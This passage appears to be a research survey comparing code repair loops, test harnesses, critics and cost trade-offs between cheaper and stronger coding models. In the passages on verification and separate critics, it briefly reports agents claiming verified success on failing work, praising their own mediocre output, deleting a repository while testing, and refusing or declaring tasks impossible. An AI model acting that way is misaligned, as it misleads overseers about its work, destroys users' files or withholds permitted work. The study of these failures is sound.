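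The repair loop in this study had access to all the tests used to grade the results, so it could not produce a false pass. Repair achieved these modest gains with better tests than most programmers have.

### Feedback from a stronger model or a person

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models could often write a fix but could not work out what was wrong. To test this, they had a stronger model explain each failure and the weaker one write the code. The table shows the share of these repairs that passed.

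| Writes the code | Explains the failure | Benchmark | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | HumanEval | 9.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 20.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | HumanEval | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | HumanEval | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | APPS | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | APPS | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | APPS | 10.8% |

With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-3.5 repaired its APPS programs about as often as GPT-4 repaired its own, but the rates are only roughly comparable because the two models were fixing different failures. In every pairing where a weaker model used a stronger model's explanations, it beat both its own self-repair and its pass@k baseline at every budget.

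This is good evidence that diagnosis was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that the pairing saves money. The budgets are measured in programs or tokens, so they don't account for a GPT-4 token costing more than a Code Llama token. A buyer would also want to know whether GPT-4 could have solved the task itself for what its explanation cost.

People explained failed programs better than GPT-4 did. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers, nearly all graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. With the human explanations, 52.6% of repairs passed, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's own. On the few competition-level tasks, the pass rates were 14.67% and 3.67%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The human explanations sometimes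 expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4's never did. The researchers did not record how long the participants took, so the cost of their help cannot be estimated from the study.

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger gains from giving models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. In one setting, the feedback combined compiler messages with advice from GPT-4o, which had access to the correct solution. DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, went from 35.2% to 83.1%, far above the 46.0% that GPT-4 scored without feedback. GPT-4 with the same feedback reached 92.5%. The result shows that a small model can follow excellent advice, but a team that already had the correct solution would not need the small model.

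### Correction without an outside check

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model could correct its work by rereading it, without tests. They asked a model to answer maths and general-knowledge questions, look for problems in its answers, and then answer again.

Earlier work had reported big improvements from this procedure, but it had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept right first attempts from being changed. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school maths problems after two rounds. The models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and on the maths problems GPT-3.5 more often spoiled a correct answer than fixed an incorrect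 one.

Huang and colleagues, like Olausson and colleagues, called for comparing methods at equal compute. With nine responses, a debate among several copies of a model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

They exempted code, where running a program against unit tests gives the model reliable outside information. Results from the two 2023 loops fit this. On TransCoder, Self-Debug raised GPT-4's score from 77.3% to at most 78.4% without execution and to 90.4% with it. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 60% to 68%, but removing the tests and keeping the written reflections lowered it to 52%. On MBPP, however, GPT-4 gained 3.6 points from Self-Debug without running any code. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted self-feedback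 alone succeeded on general tasks, but found good results where reliable external feedback was available.

### When the model writes the tests

Running tests that a model wrote itself is only partly an outside check, because the expected results come from the same model that wrote the code. *AgentCoder* (2023), an early response to this problem, gave test writing to a separate agent. With GPT-4, its tests were 89.6% accurate on HumanEval, about ten percentage points better than the next-best system.

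Accuracy of around 90% is too low for self-written tests. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests per problem and use them to repair their programs. They also repeated the process with the benchmark's correct tests. The table shows results after two rounds of repair on a version of HumanEval with many more grading tests. In both rounds, the model saw the details of each failure.

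| Model | First attempt | Repair with correct tests | Repair with its own tests | Problems on which all its own tests were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 44.5% |

Every model did better with correct tests and worse with tests it wrote itself. With its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below that of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's unrevised first attempts.

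GPT-4o got the expected output right in 89.8% of its tests, but one wrong test out of ten is enough to reject a correct program. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a correct program, then changed it to match a test that expected the answer 1 where the problem statement implied 4. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of problems whose tests were all correct fell from 59.2% to 48.2%, and the pass rate after repair also fell slightly.

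The damage was smaller on 450 harder competition problems. Most first attempts there were wrong, so a failed test was more likely to point to a real bug. GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when it saw only that its program had failed, and to 48.0% when it also saw the details. The other three models gained nothing or got worse. Showing only the failure generally did less harm than showing the details, probably because the details include the wrong expected answer, which the model can copy.

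Chen, Tao and colleagues therefore removed the expected answers. They ran the program on the test inputs, showed the model how the program's variables changed at each step, and let the model decide whether the behaviour was right. GPT-4o's score rose from 87.8% to 88.4% on the extended HumanEval and from 46.0% to 47.6% on the competition problems. The gains are small, and Llama's score on MBPP still fell, but this format avoided most of the harm.

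### From functions to repositories

Newer models make better use of a failure message than the ones in these experiments. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated the comparison between repair and fresh attempts on HumanEval, with five tries each. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of problems by repair and 90.9% by fresh attempts, and repair used less than half the tokens. Qwen3 32B did equally well with both, and only the smallest of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh attempts. The two methods used different sampling settings, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Verma found that on small models, Reflexion's written notes reduced the copying of failed code but never significantly beat blind retrying, and used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens.

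In Arimbur's results, the repair loop did not narrow the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MBPP, four rounds of repair raised Llama from 55.6% to 71.6%, which beat the first attempts of five of the six larger models. But Gemini rose from 63.8% to 93.8%, so its lead grew from 8.2 points to 22.2. On HumanEval, the gap stayed at 19.5 points. The blind-retry calculation, in which the weaker model catches up, leaves out the stronger model's advantage in interpreting failures.

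A fresh attempt at a short function uses a few hundred tokens, and the prompt already contains everything the model needs. An agent that starts over in a large codebase also loses what it learned by searching the code, so repair probably has an advantage there that Olausson and colleagues could not have measured. Running code is also more informative in a repository, because it can show how unfamiliar parts of the program behave.

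Good tests, however, are harder to find. Olausson and colleagues noted that real specifications are often incomplete and that ready-made tests for each piece of code are unlikely to exist. An agent may therefore rely on tests it writes itself, and the 2025 results are a reason to check how accurate those tests are before using them to reject working code. Comparisons still need an equal-budget baseline, though each attempt now costs far more to run.

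## Cheaper models with a test loop against stronger models without one

By 2026, coding agents could build a whole web service or game from a written description. This allowed direct comparisons between a cheaper model in a self-testing harness and a stronger model without one, with both graded on hidden tests. In several of these comparisons, the cheaper model matched or beat the stronger one, but the two setups usually differed in more than testing.

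### One web service, built 40 times

Naresh Jain's *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports the clearest result in a cheaper model's favour. Jain had agents build the same small web service 40 times, ten times each with GPT-6 Sol in a self-testing harness, Sol alone, GPT-6 Luna in the harness, and Luna alone. Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's.

The service handles product searches for an online shop. It has to check each request, call a separate order system, check the reply, and send a message announcing the first product found through Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. It also has to handle failures in specified ways. For example, if a request to create something times out, the service should return code 202, which means "accepted but not finished", and a link for checking progress.

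Every agent started from the same detailed brief and worked in Codex at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it acts. The agents with the harness also received specifications of the service's interfaces, worked examples, and tools for checking their work against both. When an agent finished, a separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that the agent had never seen. Jain accepted a service only if it started and passed all 178.

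Luna passed 3 of 10 runs without the harness and all 10 with it, at an average cost of $0.273 a run. Sol passed all 10 either way, at $0.406 a run without the harness and $2.679 with it. Luna with the harness therefore matched Sol without it for a third less. With the harness, Sol used about 10.5 times as many tokens and took nearly three times as long. In exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed the task on the first try, so Luna was the only model Jain tried that had room to improve.

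Luna's failed runs came close to passing. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary on Jain's article by an AI agent called Foma, relays that they passed 94.8% of the functional checks, and that each run passed at least 144 of the 178. Some services answered a timed-out creation with an error code instead of 202. Some attached an unexpected header to their Kafka messages. One program looked for its password under `ORDER_API_API_KEY`, but the launch settings supplied it as `ORDER_API_KEY`.

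A loop easily fixes mistakes like these. Luna could already solve this task without help, and did so in three of ten runs. Its errors were small and showed up as soon as something checked for them. Foma therefore recommends running the cheaper model several times on the real task before building a harness. A loop adds nothing if the model passes every run, but will probably help if it passes only some.

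### How much ten out of ten proves

Luna with the harness and Sol each passed all ten runs, so by the usual 95% standard, either model's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%. A model that passes 69% of the time would pass ten times in a row about once in 40 tries. If Sol passes every time, Luna would need 72 straight passes to show, by the same standard, that its rate was within 5 points of Sol's.

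The evidence that the harness improved Luna is much stronger. If the harness had no effect, a gap as large as 3 of 10 against 10 of 10 would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

Luna's cost advantage also holds up fairly well. At $0.273 a run, Luna would match the cost per accepted result of a Sol that never fails if it passed 67% of the time, which is just below the plausible range for its pass rate. But this leaves out the work of preparing the specifications, examples and checks. Luna saved about 13 cents a run, so it would take about 750 runs to pay for one hour of an engineer who costs $100 an hour. A team that builds a service once will not recover that cost, but a team that already writes such specifications may spend very little extra.

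### Tests or extra information

The harnessed agents had both more tests and more information than the others, so Jain's experiment cannot separate the two effects. The worked examples covered the failure responses, where Luna made some of its mistakes. An agent that had read these examples might have returned the right code without running any tests. The wrong password name looks more like a mistake that testing would catch, because the program would fail as soon as the agent launched it with the real settings. To separate the effects, Jain would need another group of agents with the specifications but no way to test against them. According to Foma, Jain acknowledges this, and also that he tested one new service, with an unusually detailed brief.

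The harness also had better checks than most loops. They came from specifications that already defined exactly what the service should do, so they probably agreed closely with the 178 hidden tests. When Chen, Tao and colleagues had models write their own tests in 2025, the loop often made the code worse. Jain's company, Specmatic, makes tools for contract testing, which checks a service's messages against a specification, as his harness did. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, although his results for Sol count against the harness.

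Other small experiments suggest the result depends on how hard the task is for the cheaper model. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 eight tasks, twice each. One harness provided only a shell, an optional notes file and a running total of time and cost. The other required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify.

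| Model | Harness | Runs passed | Cost of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | minimal | 16 of 16 | $0.141 |
| Haiku 5.5 | required workflow | 14 of 16 | $0.190 |
| Opus 5.5 | minimal | 16 of 16 | $0.584 |
| Opus 5.5 | required workflow | 15 of 16 | $0.774 |

Haiku matched Opus at a quarter of the cost without any required testing, because the tasks were easy for both. All three failures came from a 35-second build in a harness that cut off every command after 20 seconds, so they are not evidence that verification itself does harm. Eight tasks are too few to conclude much more.

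On harder work, the stronger model can cost less to use. In Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, agents wrote a program for the compression format Zstd from its published specification. The older GPT-5.6 Sol passed all the hidden tests in about 63% of runs at medium effort, for $3.50 a run, and in 77% at very high effort, for $5.50 a run. GPT-6 Astra passed them in over 99% of runs, for about $1 a run. Each accepted result therefore cost about $5.60 with Sol at medium effort, $7.10 with Sol at very high effort, and $1 with Astra, although Astra had the highest price per token in the GPT-6 range. Asking Sol to use a particular testing method mostly made its results worse.

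A loop therefore seems most useful for tasks that the cheaper model can solve but often gets slightly wrong, such as Jain's service.

### Larger programs and games

In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a loop on much bigger jobs. Their software runs on top of an existing harness and calls the same model in three roles. A planner reads the requirements and the latest test report, then picks at most three priorities. A developer makes the changes and tests them as it goes. A tester runs a read-only copy of the result and records which requirements it could and could not confirm. The planner uses that record to start the next round. The loop never uses the graders' hidden tests or scores.

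They compared three rounds of this loop with a single pass by the same agent. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, ran in Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a harness called OpenCode, and MiniMax-M3 in one called Pi. They used three benchmarks:

- ProgramBench gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the new program passes.
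- GameCraft-Bench asks for a playable game from a written description. A rubric scores the game out of 100. Yan and colleagues used 45 of its 140 tasks.
- FrontierSWE has hard engineering and research tasks, each with its own reward, which can exceed 1. They used 15 of its 17 tasks.

| Model | ProgramBench, plain | ProgramBench, loop | GameCraft-Bench, plain | GameCraft-Bench, loop | FrontierSWE, plain | FrontierSWE, loop |
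|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.41% | 66.50% | 49.58 | 71.52 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.27% | 57.56% | 26.90 | 48.98 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 35.83% | 52.68% | 42.16 | 58.78 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

On ProgramBench, the loop helped the weaker models more, but neither caught up with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek with the loop finished about 3 points behind GPT-5.5 without it, and MiniMax with the loop finished about 8 points behind. Giving all three models the loop reduced GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek from 15 points to 9 and its lead over MiniMax from 25 to 14.

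These scores measure the share of tests passed, not how many programs were finished. A program that passes 58% of its tests is not usable, and Jain rejected services from Luna that passed about 95%. Even if the average scores had been equal, the models might have produced different numbers of acceptable programs.

The other two benchmarks look better for the cheaper models. On GameCraft-Bench, MiniMax with the loop beat plain GPT-5.5 by 9 points, and DeepSeek with the loop matched it. But GPT-5.5 had only one pass at each game, while the others had three. As a control, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 two more passes without the loop, each with a short prompt to continue developing and testing the game. Its score rose from 49.58 to 58.24, almost level with MiniMax's 58.78.

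The full loop raised GPT-5.5's score by 21.9 points, compared with 8.7 points in the control, where the model simply continued working. When Yan and colleagues kept the loop but withheld the tester's report from the planner, the score fell by 6.3 points. Three rounds of the loop used 8.4 million tokens a game, compared with 6.3 million for three plain passes, but two rounds scored higher than three plain passes and used only 5.7 million. Separate planning and testing therefore helped GPT-5.5, but Yan and colleagues did not run these controls on the two weaker models.

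The rubric also limits what GameCraft-Bench can show about correctness. A game that does not run scores zero, but 70% of a running game's score depends on the depth of its content, its art and its presentation. A model can gain many of those points by adding levels and improving graphics, which takes a different skill from fixing bugs.

On FrontierSWE, MiniMax with the test loop averaged 0.55, compared with 0.31 for GPT-5.5 without it. Nearly all of that lead comes from two tasks: designing an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and speeding up a model component. MiniMax beat GPT-5.5 on both even without the loop. Across the other 13 tasks, MiniMax with the loop and GPT-5.5 without it both average 0.24. Every model received zero reward in every round on four of the 15 tasks, so these seem to be weaknesses that three rounds of testing did not fix.

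Yan and colleagues ran each game and each FrontierSWE task only once per condition, so chance could account for some of the differences. The models also ran in different harnesses, so comparisons between them reflect the harness as well as the model. The comparison between the plain agent and the loop is fair within each pairing of model and harness.

The results are in tokens, not prices. In its first round on FrontierSWE, MiniMax used 1,117 million tokens, compared with 103 million for GPT-5.5's plain run. Providers count cached text differently, so the ratio is rough. If it is close to right, MiniMax's price per token would have to be less than a tenth of GPT-5.5's for even the first of its three rounds to cost less than GPT-5.5's whole run.

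### The claim that Claude Haiku topped Terminal-Bench

In Lee, Nair and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 with an automatically tuned harness scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That ranked first among Haiku agents, but it was 20 points below the lowest Claude Opus 4.6 score in the paper's comparison, 58.0%. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, misreported the result in its post *Omar Khattab's DSPy Follow-Up*, which claimed that Haiku had scored 76.4% and beaten systems built on much larger models. The 76.4% was Opus 4.6's score.

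Meta-Harness uses one coding agent to improve another's harness. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, reads the code, scores and full logs of the harnesses tried so far and writes new ones. A typical search evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The search can change any part of the harness, so its gains can't be attributed specifically to testing.

Lee and colleagues list four harnesses with results for both models, which makes it possible to see what better harnesses did to the gap.

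| Harness | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5% | 58.0% | 30.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% | 34.6 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% | 41.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 37.6% | 76.4% | 38.8 |

Both models improved, but Opus gained more points, and the gap between them was wider in the tuned harness than in Claude Code or Terminus 2. Haiku gained more relative to its starting score, but it still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

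Even these gains may be partly an artefact of the search. Lee and colleagues checked the harness's code for answers to specific tasks, but they tuned the harness and measured its final score on the same 89 tasks. *Meta-Harness* defends this as standard practice for a small and expensive benchmark. *Harness Evolution, Rethought* compared automatically tuned harnesses with simpler uses of the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tuned harnesses scored 67.4, slightly below the untuned baseline's 68.2, and running several plain attempts in parallel scored 72.3.

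A better example of a small model catching up on this benchmark is Barakhov's *How Far Can a Small Coding Model Go With a Better Harness?* Barakhov built a harness for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which scored 61.6% ± 1.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over five runs of each task. The score was similar to those of leaderboard entries running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and close to the 62.9% that Opus 4.6 scored in Terminus 2. The recorded model calls cost $27 for the whole benchmark, or about 6 cents a run. But Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% or more in harnesses tuned as carefully as Barakhov's.

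A required test loop cannot explain the result, because Barakhov removed it. An early version of the harness moved the agent through fixed stages, including verification, and used a separate program to check acceptance criteria, but neither improved the score. The model could still run any tests it chose, and the harness returned failed commands to it with at most one reminder to try something else. Barakhov credits much of the gain to short notes that the harness added to the prompt when they were relevant to the task. One note gives the exact setting for cracking a 7z archive's password, and the benchmark's tasks include hash cracking. As in Jain's experiment, extra information could account for part of the improvement. Barakhov did not run the full benchmark without the notes, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

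The five runs per task also show that extra attempts would have added little. The model solved 46 of the 89 tasks every time, 16 some of the time and 27 never. It solved 70% of tasks at least once, only 8 points above its single-run score. If every task had been equally hard, that share would have been about 99%. Some of the 27 tasks failed for reasons that a test loop doesn't address, such as missing files in the container, a refusal to process a video, and a task that the model declared impossible.

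### Calling the stronger model after a failed test

Jain's results allow a rough estimate of what a cascade would have cost on his task, though he did not test one. In a cascade, the harness calls the stronger model only after the cheaper model's result fails the tests.

At a twentieth of Sol's price per token, a plain Luna run would cost about 2 cents if it used as many tokens as a plain Sol run, and about 6 cents if it used three times as many. Suppose that a team runs the 178 acceptance tests after every attempt, that plain Luna passes 30% of the time, and that Sol always passes. The average costs per accepted service are then:

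| Policy | If a plain Luna run costs 2 cents | If it costs 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Sol without the harness | $0.41 | $0.41 |
| Luna with the harness | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Plain Luna once, then Sol | $0.30 | $0.34 |
| Plain Luna up to three times, then Sol | $0.18 | $0.27 |
| Plain Luna until a run passes | $0.07 | $0.20 |

On these assumptions, the cheapest policy is to run plain Luna repeatedly, without harness feedback. Luna's own tokens cost so little that failing seven times in ten adds little to the total. The estimate is fragile because three passes in ten are consistent with a true pass rate as low as 7%. At that rate, this policy would take about 15 runs and cost between $0.30 and $0.90. Switching to Sol after three failed tries protects against such a long run of failures.

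All three cascade and retry policies also need the acceptance tests in advance. Jain had them because he was running an experiment, but a team that has to write 178 good tests first will probably spend far more on that than on any of the models. The figures also come from one task that both models could solve, so they leave out tasks that neither model can solve.

Direct experiments on agents have given less encouraging results for pairing two models. According to Foma, Anthropic gave a model with 9 billion parameters access to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, either as a tool to consult or as a helper that offered unasked advice. Neither arrangement significantly improved the small model's results at setting up the software for running a model, even after training meant to teach it to use advisers. Anthropic's explanation is that small models do not know what to ask, so a large model should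 direct the small ones. Barakhov also tried sending work to two different models and dropped the idea because it did not help.

A cascade triggered by a failed test avoids part of the problem that Anthropic describes, because the harness controls when to call the stronger model, and the stronger model takes over the task instead of giving advice that the weaker one may not understand. Hudes's experiment is closer to this design. Its harness switched a model to its slower reasoning mode after repeated failures, which worked better than quick retries alone.

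## Adding checking steps around the same model

In most of the direct comparisons, the better harness added information or a new workflow as well as tests, so it is hard to tell how much the checking contributed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the models, the tasks and the basic harness the same and varied only the checking. It compared 17 designs with a plain baseline on seven models, including two from DeepSeek that differ about twelvefold in price.

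The team took 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, and planned three runs of each task for every model and design. Hidden tests graded the results. Averaged over the seven models, the baseline passed 55.1% of runs on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Four points at which a harness can step in

Zhang and colleagues sort the designs into four layers, by the point in the run at which the harness intervenes.

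Initial instructions are a paragraph the harness adds before the agent starts work. They tell the agent to run what it changed the way a user would, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong. One design puts the paragraph in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions to the model, and another adds it to the user's request.

After an edit, or on every third turn after the first edit, the harness sends the agent a reminder to run the changed program before continuing. It sends at most four reminders per run.

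With a completion gate, the harness sends the agent one more message when it tries to finish, then accepts the result the next time it stops. Some of the eight gates tell the agent to reread or run its changes. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place. Every agent that reaches one of these gates gets the same message, even if its work is correct. Two of the gates also send their message once 80% of the time limit has passed, in case the agent hasn't tried to stop by then.

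In independent review, a critic that starts with an empty context checks the finished work. The critic for all seven models was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model from Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs it also receives a full record of the agent's session. It lists the requirements and tests each one by running the software, but may not alter the work. If it objects, the agent receives its findings and can revise once. The harness accepts the result without another review.

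| Layer | Designs | Average gain, Terminal-Bench | Average gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to baseline, Terminal-Bench | Cost relative to baseline, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 (rejections only) | 1.48 to 1.56 (rejections only) |
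| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Independent review by a critic slightly lowered the cost per accepted result on SWE-bench Verified. The critic and the revisions that followed added at most 4% to the bill, while the number of solved tasks rose by a larger percentage. On Terminal-Bench, the extra cost of review and the extra solved tasks roughly cancelled out. Gates that always reject the work raised the cost per accepted result by more than a third on both benchmarks. A gentler gate, which asked for a recheck and could fire early, cost 1.13 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and 1.20 times on SWE-bench Verified, for gains of 4.8 and 4.1 percentage points.

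### What the agents did with the extra checks

In the Terminal-Bench baseline, agents seldom tested right after editing. V4-Pro ran a recognisable check in the same turn as an edit or before the next edit for only 9.5% of its edits, and V4-Flash for 13.3%. No model exceeded 16.5%. An agent that makes ten edits and then tests once would score 10% on this measure, so the low rates don't prove carelessness. They also don't suggest that V4-Flash, the cheaper DeepSeek model, skips checks more often than V4-Pro.

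When an after-edit reminder was sent as a user message, agents ran a command within two turns 90% to 97% of the time. Average output fell by 14% to 25% on Terminal-Bench, even though the pass rate rose. But the commands did not always test the right thing. After one reminder, Kimi K2.7 Code confirmed that a document compiled but missed that some of its word substitutions broke the task's rules. V4-Flash cut a database query from four minutes to under a second and confirmed that the output was unchanged, but the grader allowed only 5% more time than its reference solution took.

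The regex-log task shows how a critic can do better than the agent's own tests. The agent must write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. MiniMax M2.5's baseline run tried 39 examples and passed them all, but failed the hidden test. Its pattern found only dates that came after the address, and its examples followed the same assumption.

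In the run with a critic, MiniMax made the same mistake and declared the work done. The critic then tried a line that broke MiniMax's assumption by putting the date first, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The critic reported seven of eight requirements met and sent back the failing line. MiniMax needed about a dozen more steps to get the pattern right, and the result passed.

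In another MiniMax run, an unconditional rejection led to the same repair. After the agent passed its own tests, the harness returned a message that the task was incomplete. The agent then wrote more varied tests, tried a line with the date first and fixed the pattern. The rejection contained no information about the bug, so MiniMax was able to find it on its own once it kept looking.

More testing can also do harm. In the git-multibranch task, the agent sets up a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages, each with exact required wording. Kimi finished the set-up and reported that it had verified the whole workflow. A gate then prompted it to run the result the way a real user would. Kimi wrote an end-to-end test that pushed new text to both branches, left that text in place and reported success. The run failed because the pages had the wrong wording. In a plain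 run, Kimi had restored the required text and passed.

Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task after being told at the start to test its work. To prepare for another test, it deleted the repository, which also removed the script that published the pages. A builder can prevent both failures by running tests on a copy, as Yan and colleagues did when they gave their tester a read-only version of each project.

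### Separating the critic from the builder

In 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of why a separate evaluator helps. Agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first, but the engineer found it much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

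The engineer's harness had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator built the software, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and graded it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what counted as done. One stage of building a video game maker had 27 criteria. If any score fell below a threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

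Getting useful reviews took several rounds of tuning. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems and approved the work anyway, or tested only the obvious paths. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the game maker cost more than 20 times as much to build in this harness as with a single agent. The harness's game responded to the player's controls, unlike the single agent's. This is one example without hidden tests, and the extra money paid for more than checking because the planner had also expanded the job to 16 features. After moving to Opus 4.6, the engineer reduced the evaluator to a review at the end of the build. The generator could now handle many tasks that had needed the evaluator, which remained worth its cost only on work that the model could not do reliably alone.

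If that is right, a critic should help a cheaper model on more tasks, because a cheaper model reaches its limits sooner. The critic also has to find faults that the builder missed, and reading the code may not be enough. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 competition-style problems both without review and with a separate reviewer, whose prompt asked for a written review and did not tell it to run anything. With two independent reviewers, it solved 75%. The figure rose to 87% only when another model call challenged the reviewer's findings before the builder saw them.

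On SWE-bench Verified, the same arrangement raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 75.2%, or 18 more tasks out of 500, using about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also caused some failures. One issue asked for a new option in a table-writing tool. The reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a related function separately, and the builder added code for that case. The larger patch failed the hidden tests, while a plain run's 24-line patch had passed them. Zhang and colleagues prohibited this kind of review by instructing their critic to judge only the task's own requirements.

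Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, found stronger evidence against reviewing finished work. Their software searches for changes to an existing harness and keeps those that help. On two benchmarks of questions about long records, it tried auditors that re-examined every finished answer. One auditor repaired 5 answers and broke 9, and another improved 2 and damaged 6, so the search dropped both. It kept checks that acted earlier, such as comparing a note with its source when the agent stored it.

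Those auditors judged answers to questions, which can't be run like code, so the result may not carry over to coding tasks. The search also kept no reviewer of finished work on hard Terminal-Bench tasks, but there it tried such reviewers only in cut-down versions of the method. The harness it kept raised the share of hidden checks passed on eight test tasks from 63.7% to 70.3% at almost no extra cost. Neither this harness nor the original passed every check on any task, so the number of accepted results stayed at zero.

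Zhang and colleagues also tested adding more critics and more rounds of revision. On Terminal-Bench, one critic and one round of revision gave an average pass rate of 62.7% at $0.47 a run. Four critics reporting together gave 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77. The four critics cost less than the four rounds because the agent revises only once, after all of them have reported. The three additional critics cost about $4.80 for each extra task solved, compared with an average of $0.75 per solved task with a single critic. The effect of a second round varied by model, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

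Eighteen visual tasks, such as games and interactive 3D scenes, had no simple pass or fail, so people compared the results without knowing which version was which. They preferred the critic's version by 13.2 to 23.8 points, depending on the design. Much of this margin came from Qwen3.8-Max. In the design where the critic saw only the changes, its margin was 82.8 points, while the other six models averaged about 11. V4-Flash and V4-Pro had nearly equal margins in that design, at 12.5 and 12.9 points.

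### Whether DeepSeek V4-Flash catches V4-Pro

At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, V4-Pro costs $1.791 per million fresh input tokens and $3.582 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as V4-Flash. Cached input costs only five times as much. A run with a million cached tokens, 100,000 fresh ones and 20,000 output tokens would cost about eight times as much on V4-Pro (40 cents) as on V4-Flash (5 cents).

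The critic is expensive relative to V4-Flash. Its output tokens cost four times as much, and one review cost about 3.5 cents, judging by the 14 cents that four critics cost together. A review would therefore add around 70% to the cost of the 5-cent run, far more than the average increase across the seven models. A gate that raised the cost by half would be slightly cheaper. With either check, V4-Flash would still cost less than a quarter as much as plain V4-Pro.

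V4-Flash gained at most 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench, with a critic that saw the whole session, and 10.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, with either of two completion gates. It therefore matches plain V4-Pro only if it starts no further behind than that on each benchmark. A buyer who chose one design in advance might gain less. The critic that works from the task and the changes, for example, added 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.4 on SWE-bench Verified, enough to close only a small gap.

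The two models are close on short problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a newer model, gives them ratings of 3,289 and 3,348 on the contest site Codeforces. These ratings are weak evidence of how the models compare on long terminal tasks, where an agent has to keep track of its work over many steps.

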